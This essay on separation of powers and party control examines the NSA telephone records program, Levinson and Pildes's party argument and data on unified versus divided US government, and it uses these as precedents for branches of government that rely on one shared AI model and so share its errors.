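# Unified party control and party-states as precedents for branches of government that share an AI system

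## Formal separation and real independence

Most modern constitutions divide public power among a legislature that makes laws, an executive that carries them out and courts that apply them to particular cases. This separation of powers is partly a safeguard, because a bad measure has several chances to fail if several bodies have to go along with it. But one party can control all of those bodies while the text of the constitution stays the same, as American parties sometimes do for a few years and communist parties did for decades. Artificial intelligence raises a related worry, because staff in a legislature, a ministry and a court may all come to rely on the same AI model for research, drafting and advice. The long history of party control shows what happens to separate institutions when something joins them together. It is less clear how much of that history applies to AI, since a party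 and an AI model join institutions in different ways.

### Three branches and one set of telephone records

An American surveillance program shows how three branches can approve a measure that few people outside one branch have examined. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Until 2006 the agency did this on the president's authority alone. The government then sought approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978 to authorize intelligence wiretaps. The court hears applications in secret, normally from government lawyers only. The request relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the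 Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch, gives a detailed history of what followed in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The government's lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because the NSA's method of analysis needed all of them. They did not discuss whether Section 215 allowed a court to order companies to hand over, each day, records that did not exist when the order was issued. They also did not mention that records obtained under that section go to the FBI, not the NSA, or that a separate privacy statute arguably forbade the telephone companies to share the records at all.

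In May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard granted the request in a ten-page order, much of it rules for handling the data. He wrote no opinion explaining why the law allowed the program. The court then renewed its permission about every ninety days. It addressed the privacy statute in December 2008, after the government had raised the problem. But no judge of the court explained the program's legal basis until August 2013, after a contractor, Edward Snowden, had leaked the program's existence to the press.

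Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011, each time when it was about to expire. The intelligence and judiciary committees had received the court's first order and the government's application. Other members had at most a short briefing paper with no legal analysis, which they had to read in a secure room and leave there with any notes. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass the paper on, so representatives outside the two committees voted without seeing it.

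The two lapses were connected. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing in February 2014 that the attorney general had to send Congress the surveillance court's major legal rulings only if the court had written an opinion (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2015). Judge Howard had not written one, so the attorney general had nothing to send.

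The executive branch did not have firm control of the program either. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been automatically scanning incoming call records against a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard of suspicion. The agency had described the process to the court inaccurately for more than two years. Its director explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no bad faith, so the case shows that control can fail without a conspiracy.

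From the outside, oversight appeared to be in order. In June 2013 President Obama assured the public that members of Congress had been "consistently informed on exactly what we're doing," as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *'Nobody Is Listening To Your Telephone Calls,' Obama Says* (2013). He also cited oversight by federal judges (The Washington Times, 2013).

Informed people disagreed about whether the program was illegal. The board condemned it by three votes to two, on party lines. At the same hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley pointed out that fifteen judges of the surveillance court had reauthorized it, and that two of the three ordinary trial judges to consider the question had found it lawful. In 2015 a federal appeals court sided with the board's majority in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The appeals judges also rejected the argument that Congress had endorsed the program by extending the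 statute, since many members had not known about it. In a footnote, the judges suggested that their reading of the statute differed from the surveillance court's because they had heard lawyers argue both sides.

Party loyalty explains little of this. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the court first approved the program. Democrats held all three at the first extension, and the parties shared control at the second. But the judges and most legislators relied on the same source, the officials who ran the program, for nearly everything they knew about it. Some of them may have understood the program well and agreed with it, and counting approvals cannot distinguish them from those who never examined it.

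### Means and motives

Formal separation is the legal division of public power among bodies with their own members, powers and procedures. The telephone case had a great deal of it. In the strictest version, each branch keeps to its own function and no one belongs to more than one branch. The philosopher Waldron takes this version from the political theorist M.J.C. Vile in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013). *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), by the legal scholar Sunstein, divides the idea into six prohibitions, each of which bars one branch from using a power that belongs to another. For example, courts may not legislate and legislatures may not judge.

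Both writers distinguish these prohibitions from checks and balances. A check is one public body's power to stop, delay, expose or reverse what another does, such as a president's veto or a court's power to strike down a statute. The two ideas overlap in practice. In Sunstein's example, a legislature makes an act a crime but must leave the executive to choose whom to prosecute. This benefits citizens because two layers of government must agree before anyone goes to prison. Sunstein adds that the benefit depends on how institutions behave. If the executive is lazy or corrupt, its freedom to do nothing may leave people worse off.

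The benefit also depends on the second layer deciding for itself. Substantive independence is a real likelihood that one body would refuse or expose what another body wants when it has reason to. It is a matter of degree, and reading a constitution will not reveal how much there is. Waldron makes a similar point in discussing John Locke, who argued that legislators will take care over the laws they make if somebody else can apply those laws to them. Waldron writes that putting the powers in different hands is necessary for this but not sufficient, because legislators and executive officials can collude through their party (he credits the observation to the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes).

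Madison gave the classic account of what independence requires in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution. He thought each branch should have "a will of its own," so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others and should not depend on the others for their pay. Without security of pay, he thought, any other independence would be "merely nominal." He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because the method of choosing them should aim at competence and permanent tenure would soon free them from any feeling of debt to whoever had appointed them.

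Madison's main safeguard was to give the officials of each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers, such as a veto, and the motives are reasons to use them. Madison expected ambitious officials to defend the powers of their office out of self-interest, because those powers were also their own. He did not take this motive for granted, and remarked that a president might not use an absolute veto with enough firmness on ordinary occasions.

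The telephone records program suggests that officials must also be able to notice that there is something to resist, a requirement Madison did not discuss. A senator in 2011 had the means to stop the program, by voting against the extension, and an ambitious one might have had the motive. But means and motive were of little use to a senator who had no way of learning what was wrong with the program.

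### Four ways of acting as one

Separate bodies can lose their independence when the same people choose their members. Those people can fill both the legislature and the courts with officials who already agree with them, and may never need to give an order. Communist parties formalized this in the *nomenklatura*, a list of posts open only to people a party committee had approved.

Sanctions influence people already in office. A legislator who needs the party's nomination at the next election, or a judge who needs its goodwill for a promotion, has a reason to give way even when he privately disagrees. Instructions are more direct. The party leadership tells its members in each body what to do, and they do it. Selection, sanctions and instructions leave different amounts to the official's own judgment, but all three can lead an official to go along with a measure he knows is harmful.

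Officials who were chosen by different people, and who fear nobody and take orders from nobody, will still tend to reach the same conclusion if they all learned the facts from one source or heard the arguments from the same adviser. That is roughly what happened with the telephone records, where the source was a few executive agencies.

Parties work mainly through selection, sanctions and instructions, and how strongly they do so varies with the kind of regime. Unified government is the American term for one party holding the presidency, the House of Representatives and the Senate. It rarely lasts long, and the party's members can and do defy their leaders. A dominant party controls all the main institutions for long periods, although rivals can legally compete with it. In a party-state, one party staffs and directs the separate organs of the state, and nobody can lawfully replace it.

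A shared AI system is one AI model, or a set of close variants from one developer, that officials in several branches rely on for analysis, drafting or advice. It can make the branches less independent, mainly because they all draw on the same source. Suppose a government lawyer, a congressional aide and a judge's clerk had each asked the same model whether every telephone record in the country could be "relevant" to an investigation. If the model had a blind spot there, all three would probably have received the same mistaken answer, and their agreement would have looked like three independent opinions. This could have happened even if they belonged to different parties and had no fear for their careers.

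The division is rough. Parties also shape what their members know, through their own newspapers, researchers and experts. And whoever controls a shared AI system could use it to send instructions, by changing how the model answers in every office at once.

Not every failure of all three branches fits neatly under one of these headings. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. According to a history on the National Park Service website, Congress backed the order with a criminal statute without debating civil liberties, and the district courts rejected the challenges. In 1943 a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the curfew that preceded the removal, according to the law review article *Supreme Court Errors That Persist*. The policy was public and its opponents were heard in court, so secrecy cannot have been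 the reason for the failure. Wartime fear may have been enough to make the branches agree.

### What shared judgment costs

A common source of judgment can make branches of government much more likely to miss the same harmful measure, even when each branch is fairly competent. In a simple example, a legislature, an executive and a court each overlook a harmful measure 30% of the time and stop it otherwise. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all three overlook the same measure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they always share one judgment, the chance is 30%, because the second and third reviews catch nothing that the first missed.

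If three bodies each have a 30% chance of missing a problem and judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they instead share one judgment in half of all cases, that chance rises to half of 30% plus half of 2.7%, or about 16.4%, even though each body is as accurate as before. The increase comes from correlated error, the tendency of two judges, human or machine, to be wrong on the same cases more often than chance would make them. Sharing a judgment in only one case out of ten gives 5.4%, double the figure for full independence.

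These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real government or AI system. The 30% is invented, and real errors do not divide neatly into wholly shared and wholly separate cases. Researchers have measured how often different AI models err together, and those measurements are a better source of actual values. The example also assumes that a body that notices the harm will act on it, so it leaves out Madison's arguments about motives.

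The mixture is still useful for analyzing an AI system that makes its users better at their jobs. Suppose a shared system halves each body's miss rate, to 15%, but all three bodies now follow it every time. Each body has improved, but harmful measures get past all three 15% of the time, more than five times as often as they would with three fully independent bodies and the old 30% miss rate.

Independence also causes more good measures to be blocked. If each body wrongly objects to a good measure 10% of the time, and any one of them can block it, three independent bodies will block about 27% of good measures, while three that share one judgment will block only 10%.

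Assuming full independence also overstates how independently human institutions act, as the telephone records show. If the three bodies already shared a judgment in half of all cases before the AI system arrived, they were together missing 16.4% of harmful measures, and the shared system's 15% miss rate would be a slight improvement. The effect of such a system therefore depends on how independent the branches would be without it.

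## The argument that parties, not branches, do the checking

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that how far the elected branches of the United States check each other depends mainly on which parties control them. The *Harvard Law Review* published the article while Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes wrote that the truth "is closer to the opposite" of what Americans learn at school, which is that rivalry between the branches explains the success of their democracy.

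### Why a senator might not defend the Senate

Madison relied on ambitious officials to defend their branch. But a branch has no will apart from theirs, and Levinson and Pildes objected that Madison had not shown why a politician's career would depend on the strength of the branch he served in.

The older theory of the mixed constitution gave officials a reason to defend their own institution. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022), credits Aristotle with cementing the idea that the best government might mix rule by one person, by the few and by the many. Under a mixed constitution a public body can belong to a social class, as the House of Lords belonged to the British aristocracy, so a lord who defended the powers of his chamber was also defending his rank and his land. American senators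 and presidents do not come from separate classes, and today largely the same voters elect them.

Elections give these politicians other things to protect. Voters judge them on taxes, wars and prices, and seldom on whether Congress has kept its share of power. Voters also rely on party labels, so politicians from the same party tend to win and lose together. Suppose a senator is deciding whether to support an investigation of a president from her own party. A successful inquiry would make the Senate a little stronger, but she would gain little from that because she has only one of its hundred votes. If the inquiry embarrasses the president, she may lose her seat in the backlash against her party. The same embarrassment would give a senator from the other party a reason to support the investigation.

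Madison's assumption fits presidents better. A president holds the powers of the office alone, so he has a strong personal reason to expand them regardless of his party.

The framers did not plan for organized parties. In *Constitution Against Parties* (1969), the historian Richard Hofstadter found that perhaps nobody in the period saw the beginnings of a working party system in England's old division between Whigs and Tories. On the eve of the Revolution, he wrote, most colonists thought of recent English history as a decline into corruption and despotism.

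Levinson and Pildes concluded that the United States has at least two systems of separated powers under one constitution. Under divided government, the president's opponents control at least one chamber of Congress, so they have the legal powers to resist him and a reason to use them. Under unified government, Congress has the same legal powers but much less reason to use them. Government has been unified more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law.

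The gap between the two systems depends on party cohesion, the degree to which a party's members want the same things and vote together. In the mid-twentieth century, the Democratic Party included both northern liberals and southern segregationists, and the southerners often voted with Republicans, so a Democratic president could meet serious opposition from a Democratic Congress. That became less likely as conservative southerners moved to the Republican Party. Pildes (2010), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, wrote that American politics had not seen such a radical separation between the parties since the late nineteenth century.

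### Supporters of party government

Other writers had already noticed that parties reach across constitutional divisions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that party loyalties were "sometimes more binding than law" and extended a president's control into other branches. A decade earlier, the political scientist E.E. Schattschneider had described how a party can take over an office and leave only its form. Presidential electors are a familiar example. The framers expected them to use their own judgment in choosing a president, but within a few elections most were voting for their party's candidate. Lowi (1997), in *President v. Congress*, asked what the "two-party duopoly" had done to the separation of powers.

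Schattschneider favored strong parties and chaired a committee of the American Political Science Association that called in 1950 for more "responsible" parties, each with a clear program and enough discipline to carry it out. Supporters of this idea, known as responsible party government, worried that separated powers let every politician blame somebody else. They argued that if one party controlled both elected branches, voters would know whom to reward or punish. In *Party Government Under the American Constitution*, the former White House counsel Cutler recounts that Owen Roberts, who had resigned from the Supreme Court to campaign for a federal union of the world's democracies, expected party government to be the union's organizing principle.

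Levinson and Pildes shared some of these doubts about Madison's design and found it odd that courts and scholars credit it with making government accountable. But elections check a united government slowly, and voters can punish a party only for what they have found out. The telephone records program ran for more than a decade, through three presidential elections, before the government acknowledged it. Responsible party government also depends on voters being free to replace the party in power.

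### When judges rely on Congress's agreement

Jackson's opinion also set out the framework American judges still use for disputes over presidential power. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. In a "zone of twilight" between the two, Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and its silence may in practice help the president. Jackson placed the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

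The Court relied on Congress's agreement again in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The military was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, without charge. Five of the nine justices found that Congress had authorized such detention in a September 2001 resolution, which allowed the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those behind the attacks but did not mention detention. But the Court insisted that Hamdi could contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. NYU Law points out that the administration also cited the resolution to defend its surveillance program.

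Levinson and Pildes questioned what judges can infer from agreement between Congress and the president. A judge who upholds a president's action because Congress supported it may be assuming that Congress examined the action independently and could have refused. But when one cohesive party controls both branches, members of Congress may have supported the action mainly because the president belonged to their party.

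To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of a president's doubtful measures are lawful and that Congress approves 90% of the lawful ones. If Congress judges independently and approves only 30% of the unlawful ones, a measure it approves is 75% likely to be lawful. If it instead approves 90% of whatever the president wants, lawful or not, that likelihood stays at 50%, and its approval gives the judge no evidence about whether the measure is lawful.

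A defender of the courts could reply that judges do not use Congress's approval as evidence in this way. The Constitution lets Congress make law, and a statute has legal force whether its supporters voted out of conviction or party loyalty. This reply is convincing when Congress has passed a clear statute. It is weaker when judges infer permission from Congress's silence, or infer a power to detain citizens from a resolution authorizing force, because they are then partly guessing what Congress wanted.

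*Hamdi* is also an awkward example for a theory about parties. Democrats controlled the Senate in September 2001, yet no senator and only one House member voted against the resolution. Fear probably explains the agreement better than party loyalty does, as with the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942. Party control may matter more for what happened next, because by 2004 Republicans held both chambers and had little reason to complain that a Republican president was reading the resolution too broadly.

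### Courts facing a united government

Courts have no army and do not set their own budgets. If Congress and the president act together, they can rewrite a statute that a court has interpreted against them, remove some kinds of cases from the courts, or enlarge a court and fill the new seats. Each step needs legislation, which is hard to pass when each party controls part of the government. Levinson and Pildes therefore thought courts could be a meaningful check on national majorities only during divided government. In a passage that NYU Law quotes, they wrote that "strongly independent judicial review may be possible only when least necessary."

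*Youngstown* is a weaker counterexample to this argument than it seems, because Truman's government was much less unified in practice than in name. In 1952 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, yet the Court ruled against Truman. But the Democrats were deeply divided, and several justices relied on the history of a labor law that a Republican Congress had passed over Truman's veto in 1947.

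A later dispute fits the theory better. In June 2006, when Republicans controlled both elected branches, the Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that President Bush's military commissions for trying detainees were unlawful. Within four months Congress passed a statute authorizing new commissions and barring foreign detainees from challenging their detention in the ordinary courts. The Court struck down that bar in 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress. So the justices defied a united government in 2006, but that government could respond quickly. It is harder to say whether divided control emboldened them in 2008, since they might have ruled the same way anyway.

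Judges' party ties are another explanation for when courts resist. During President Trump's first term, while Republicans held both chambers, federal courts blocked early versions of his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* attributes the courts' resistance to Trump mainly to liberal judges, and notes that the conservative Supreme Court approved the ban. On this view, the courts resisted partly because judges appointed by earlier presidents allowed one party to keep opposing the other. That protection would fade as the ruling party filled vacancies. The explanation is incomplete, because George W. Bush, a Republican, appointed James Robart, the judge who halted the first ban nationwide in February 2017.

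### Disagreement inside a party

Sunstein praised the article but thought it might be overstated in places. His example was Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, who tried to protect Congress's powers against a Republican president. According to NYU Law, Specter had little success, which somewhat supports Levinson and Pildes's argument. One senator can hold hearings and protest, but he needs colleagues to join him to stop a president. Specter left the Republican Party in 2009, after his vote for President Obama's economic stimulus made him likely to lose its next primary.

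In *The Merits of Faction*, the legal scholar Elinson makes a broader objection, disputing the usual assumption that parties become more united as they move further apart. He examined the impeachments of Presidents Clinton and Trump and major attempts to change immigration, health care and social security law. He argues that under unified government, disagreement within the majority party often keeps Congress from passing the president's agenda, and that under divided government, the same kind of disagreement makes it hard for the opposition to limit the president. Knowing which party controls each branch is therefore not enough to predict how the branches will behave.

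Votes in the Senate show both effects. In July 2017 Republicans held 52 of the 100 seats, but an attempt to repeal parts of Obama's health care law failed because three of them voted against it. In 1999 they held 55 seats but did not get even a simple majority to convict Clinton, and the Constitution requires two-thirds.

Levinson and Pildes can accept much of this, since their theory already makes the effect of party control depend on how cohesive the parties are. Elinson mainly challenges the belief that modern parties are very cohesive. Pildes later argued, in *Romanticizing Democracy, Political Fragmentation, and the Decline of American Government*, that fragmentation was as important as polarization for understanding why American government was paralyzed. By fragmentation he meant the movement of power from party leaders to individual members, and from parties to outside organizations.

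But disagreement within a party helps with some checks far more than others. Suppose a president's party holds 52 Senate seats, all 48 opponents vote against it, and each of the 52 has the same independent chance of defecting. Three defections defeat a bill (with two, the vice president can break the tie). Bills fail about 9% of the time if each member has a 2% chance of defecting, and about 90% of the time if the chance is 10%. Overriding the president's veto is much harder, because 19 of the 52 must join the opposition. Even at a 10% defection rate, the chance of that is less than one in a million.

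Real senators defect in groups, over issues that divide them, so these figures exaggerate the contrast. Still, a little disagreement can deny a president new laws, but undoing what he does with powers he already has or claims to have takes much more. The telephone records program began on a president's claim of authority, so there was no new bill for dissenters to vote down.

Postell (2018) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Political Parties in America* that strong parties strengthen Congress and check the growth of executive power. This is most plausible when a party's most powerful leaders sit in Congress. In the early republic, members of Congress met by party to choose presidential candidates, and around 1900 powerful Speakers controlled the business of the House. Presidential candidates now win their nominations in primaries and dominate their party's public image, so a strong party today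 is more likely to give the president allies in Congress than to check executive power.

### Other loyalties

Five years before Levinson and Pildes, Magill's *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* also denied that branches have wills, but drew a much more reassuring conclusion. Judges often ask whether an arrangement upsets the balance between the branches. Magill replied that nobody knows what the right balance would be or how to measure it. She thought the question was incoherent anyway, because a branch consists of many people and offices with different incentives. But she also thought this variety protected the public, because officials with different constituencies, positions and ways of working were unlikely to collude to concentrate power in a few hands.

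Parties are the obvious difficulty for this argument, since a party exists to get people in different positions to work together. It can give a senator and a cabinet secretary the same reason to shield a president. Officials can also fail together without colluding, as they did over the telephone records. Varied incentives were little help to officials who did not know that anything was wrong, even in 2011, when rival parties controlled the two chambers.

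The legal scholars David Fontana and Aziz Huq raise a different doubt. They accept that party loyalty has strong effects, but they think constitutional lawyers now neglect officials' loyalty to their institutions. Such loyalty is easy to imagine in people who have spent a career in one institution and absorbed its habits.

President Franklin Roosevelt's failed attempt to expand the Supreme Court may be an example. In 1937 he asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Court, which had struck down parts of his New Deal program. Democrats held about three quarters of Senate seats, yet the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. Respect for the Court was probably one reason. But the Court had begun to uphold New Deal laws that spring, which made the plan seem less necessary, and many conservative Democrats already distrusted Roosevelt's program.

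Party loyalty and institutional loyalty are hard to tell apart when they lead to the same action. Republicans in Congress who resist a Democratic president may be defending Congress or attacking an opponent, and a discussion in The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes such resistance as partly a separation of parties. One contributor calls members who change their principles with the president's party "situational constitutionalists." Resistance to a president of one's own party is much better evidence of institutional loyalty. Judges and career officials seem more likely than legislators to show such loyalty, because they do not need a party's nomination to keep their jobs. Levinson and Pildes were writing mainly about elected politicians, so Fontana and Huq may be adding to their theory more than refuting it.

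### Parties where the constitution joins the branches

The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum extended the argument beyond the United States. He argues that parties shape the real separation of powers under every form of government. In a parliamentary system, the constitution joins the executive to the legislature, because a government needs parliament's support to stay in office. The government can usually pass what it likes if one cohesive party has a majority, but parliament may become a serious obstacle if no party does, even though the constitution has not changed.

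In January 2019, Britain's House of Commons rejected Theresa May's agreement for leaving the European Union by 432 votes to 202. She led a minority government that relied on a small Northern Irish party, and many of the votes against it came from her own party. After the election that December, Boris Johnson had a majority of 80 and passed his own agreement within weeks.

Gardbaum also looked at the voting rules that help produce these situations. Britain gives each seat to the candidate with the most votes in one district, which often turns a minority of the national vote into a large majority of seats. In 2024 Labour won about 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. Proportional systems give parties seats roughly in line with their votes, so governments more often depend on coalition partners who can withdraw their support. Proportional voting can therefore make a parliament somewhat more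 independent of the government without a formal separation of powers.

### What argument alone cannot settle

*Separation of Parties, Not Powers* gives good reasons to expect weaker checks under unified government, but it cannot show how much weaker they will be. The European Center for Populism Studies' *Professor Sullivan*, an interview with a critic of recent presidential power, makes the strong claim that party alignment has disabled both Congress and the courts. Officials with the varied incentives Magill describes would be much harder to disable. According to *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, scholars still disagree about several of the subject's basic premises.

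Evidence about behavior can narrow the disagreement, although the same behavior often has several explanations. If Congress investigates a president of its own party less often, its members may be shielding him, they may share his aims and so see less to object to, or he may have done less that deserves investigation. A president who expects resistance may also drop a plan before anyone outside his office hears of it, leaving no failed bill or court ruling for a researcher to count.

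## Statistics on unified and divided government in the United States

Political scientists have tested the party argument by counting what Congress does when the president's party controls it and when the opposing party does. The results are most consistent for oversight, in which congressional committees examine how executive agencies use their powers and money. By most measures, committees do more oversight under divided government. The results for laws are more mixed and depend on how important a law must be for researchers to count it.

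### Hearings and investigations

Figures based on the political scientist Joel Aberbach's work show that committees averaged 26.2% more oversight under divided government than under unified government between 1961 and 1977. Party control may not explain all of this difference, because the divided years all fell between 1969 and 1976, and Aberbach (1991), in *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, found that oversight had increased dramatically since the early 1970s. Committees also gained many staff during that decade, so they could have done more oversight whoever was president.

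A longer series makes it easier to separate the effect of party control from a trend over time. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, writing for Good Authority, identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014. The investigations took up nearly 12,000 days of hearings, or about a hundred days a year. Congress was consistently more willing to investigate under divided government, especially when the parties were far apart.

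David Parker and Matthew Dull studied congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004, recording their number, their length in days and the pages they produced. According to LegBranch's summary in *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), they found that divided government brought more frequent and longer investigations in the House but not in the Senate, and that popular presidents faced fewer investigations. In a later article on the House, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), Parker and Dull found that partisan committees investigated more and that committees that mainly distribute benefits to members' districts investigated less.

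These results contradicted the best-known earlier study, David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), which found that party control made little difference to investigations. Mayhew counted only investigations whose charges of executive misconduct reached the front page of *The New York Times* on at least twenty days. Scandals that large may force Congress to act whichever party controls it. But party control may matter more for the many smaller inquiries that a chairman can easily decline to open.

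More investigations do not necessarily mean better ones. In a 2016 Brookings paper, Paul Light examined the 100 most significant congressional and presidential investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012. He concluded that other factors predicted their quality and impact better than divided government did. Parker argues that majorities under divided government launch "fishing" expeditions to embarrass the administration, and that majorities under unified government protect it. If he is right, Congress may look too hard for wrongdoing under divided government and not hard enough under unified government.

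Some oversight increases when one party takes full control. MacDonald and McGrath's *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* uses two datasets on hearings covering more than sixty years and finds that committees take advantage of a newly friendly administration to revise policies left by a president of the other party. In such hearings, the committee and the agency are often allies. Counting every oversight hearing as resistance to the president will therefore overstate resistance under unified government.

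Counts of reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also need careful interpretation. *Always Watchful*, a study of GAO reports from 1995 to 2022, found that they were more common when Congress and the president had similar priorities. But GAO also decides whether agencies have spent money lawfully, and members of Congress can use those decisions against a president. Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* examined 126 of these decisions and found that Congress had requested 62. Most of the congressional requests came from the opposition party, according to Brookings' *New data on GAO's role in appropriations oversight*. So members seem to use GAO both to improve programs they support and to challenge presidents they oppose.

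Hearings are also only part of oversight. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) describes a House investigation of a group called "I'm 10-15" that never led to a hearing. Committee staff read the group's posts and emails, used reports by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general and published their findings in writing. A count of hearings would leave this investigation out. If committees are more likely to investigate without hearings when the president belongs to their own party, such counts exaggerate the effect of party control on oversight.

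### Laws, delegated power and confirmations

Mayhew's more famous finding was that Congress passed major laws at a similar rate under unified and divided government, contrary to the expectation that divided government brings deadlock. He identified 267 major laws passed between 1947 and 1990, using journalists' judgments at the time and policy experts' later assessments. Congress passed an average of 12.8 of these laws per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government.

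Sean Kelly later counted only the laws that both the journalists and the experts had considered important, and found that unified governments passed more of them. John Coleman also found that unified government produced more significant laws and responded better to changes in public opinion. In a study of 1945 to 1994, William Howell and three colleagues estimated that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%. They found no real difference for laws just below that level, and found that divided governments passed more trivial laws.

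The effect also varies over time. Stephen Ansolabehere, Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer studied 1789 to 2010 and found that unified government was associated with one more significant law per Congress in the nineteenth century and four more in the twentieth. In *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, a podcast that discusses this study, Grossmann points to huge differences between periods and presidencies that are unrelated to party control.

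Congress could check presidents to different degrees under unified and divided government even if it passed the same number of laws under each. Under divided government, the president's opponents help write the laws, so the laws may be quite different. Richard Nixon, for example, signed major environmental laws that a Democratic Congress had passed and that he might not have asked for himself.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran measured how much freedom the laws gave executive agencies. For each law, they calculated the share of provisions that delegated power to an agency, then reduced that share in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of restriction Congress had attached, such as deadlines and reporting requirements. If 30 of a law's 50 provisions delegate power and Congress uses 7 of the 14 kinds of restriction, the law's score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.3.

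Epstein and O'Halloran studied more than 250 important laws from the decades after the Second World War and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion under divided government. This supports the party argument better than a count of laws does, because it shows that legislators trust a president less when he belongs to the other party. However, Lee cites Epstein and O'Halloran's work for the possibility that agencies with less flexibility respond worse to changing circumstances.

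Supreme Court confirmations show how much the effect of divided government can change. From 1969 to 1991, Democratic Senates confirmed eight justices nominated by Republican presidents and rejected three nominees. Since then, a Senate controlled by the president's opponents has had only one opportunity to confirm a justice, in 2016, when Republicans refused to hold a hearing for President Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland. A president's own party can also block a nominee. In 2005 George W. Bush withdrew his nomination of Harriet Miers after conservatives objected to her, although Republicans held 55 Senate seats.

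### Southern Democrats and party cohesion

In the mid-twentieth century, party control was a poor predictor of how members of Congress would vote. Around 1970, the average member voted with most of their party on roughly 60 percent of the votes that divided the two parties, mainly because northern and southern Democrats were split. In recent years the figure has been about 90 percent.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 shows how large the split could be. The government was unified, and Democrats held 67 Senate seats, exactly the number of votes then needed to end a filibuster, the tactic of holding up a bill by prolonging debate. But 23 Democrats, mostly southerners, voted to let the filibuster continue, so the Democratic president needed Republican votes to pass the bill. The filibuster ended when 27 Republicans voted with the other 44 Democrats.

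Southern Democrats also investigated presidents of their own party. Kriner and Schickler cite Martin Dies and Howard Smith, Democratic chairmen who led hostile inquiries into New Deal agencies. Another southerner, J. William Fulbright, used the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to examine President Johnson's military interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. Kriner and Schickler found that under unified government, Congress routinely investigated alleged executive misconduct from the late 1930s through the 1970s but rarely did so in the more polarized periods before and after.

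The same split weakened Congress's resistance under divided government. Democrats controlled the House in May 1981, but 63 of them voted for President Reagan's budget plan. Presidents of both parties could therefore face opposition within their own party and win votes from the other. The constitutional rules were nearly the same then as they are today, which supports Levinson and Pildes's claim that party cohesion determines how much party control matters.

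This arrangement was not ideal. Many southern Democrats owed their long careers and committee chairmanships to elections in which few Black citizens could vote, and they used their independence to protect segregation.

### Large majorities and the Supreme Court

After the Civil War, Republicans held more than two thirds of both chambers, so they could pass laws over the veto of President Andrew Johnson, who opposed their program for the defeated South. In 1866 Congress passed a law shrinking the Supreme Court from ten seats to seven as justices left, which kept Johnson from filling vacancies. The army was holding William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for trial by a military commission over articles he had published. In 1868, after the Court had heard his case, Congress repealed the law that allowed the appeal, fearing that the Court would use it to strike down military rule in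 the South. The Court accepted the repeal and dismissed the case in 1869.

In 1869 Congress set the number of justices at nine, after Ulysses Grant, a Republican, became president. In February 1870 the Supreme Court ruled that creditors did not have to accept the government's paper money for debts that predated it. Grant nominated two justices the same day, and in May 1871 they joined three others to reverse the ruling. These cases support the view that courts struggle to resist a large and united majority in Congress. They also show that such a majority may not need the president's support, because Congress passed the first two measures when it and the president were bitter opponents.

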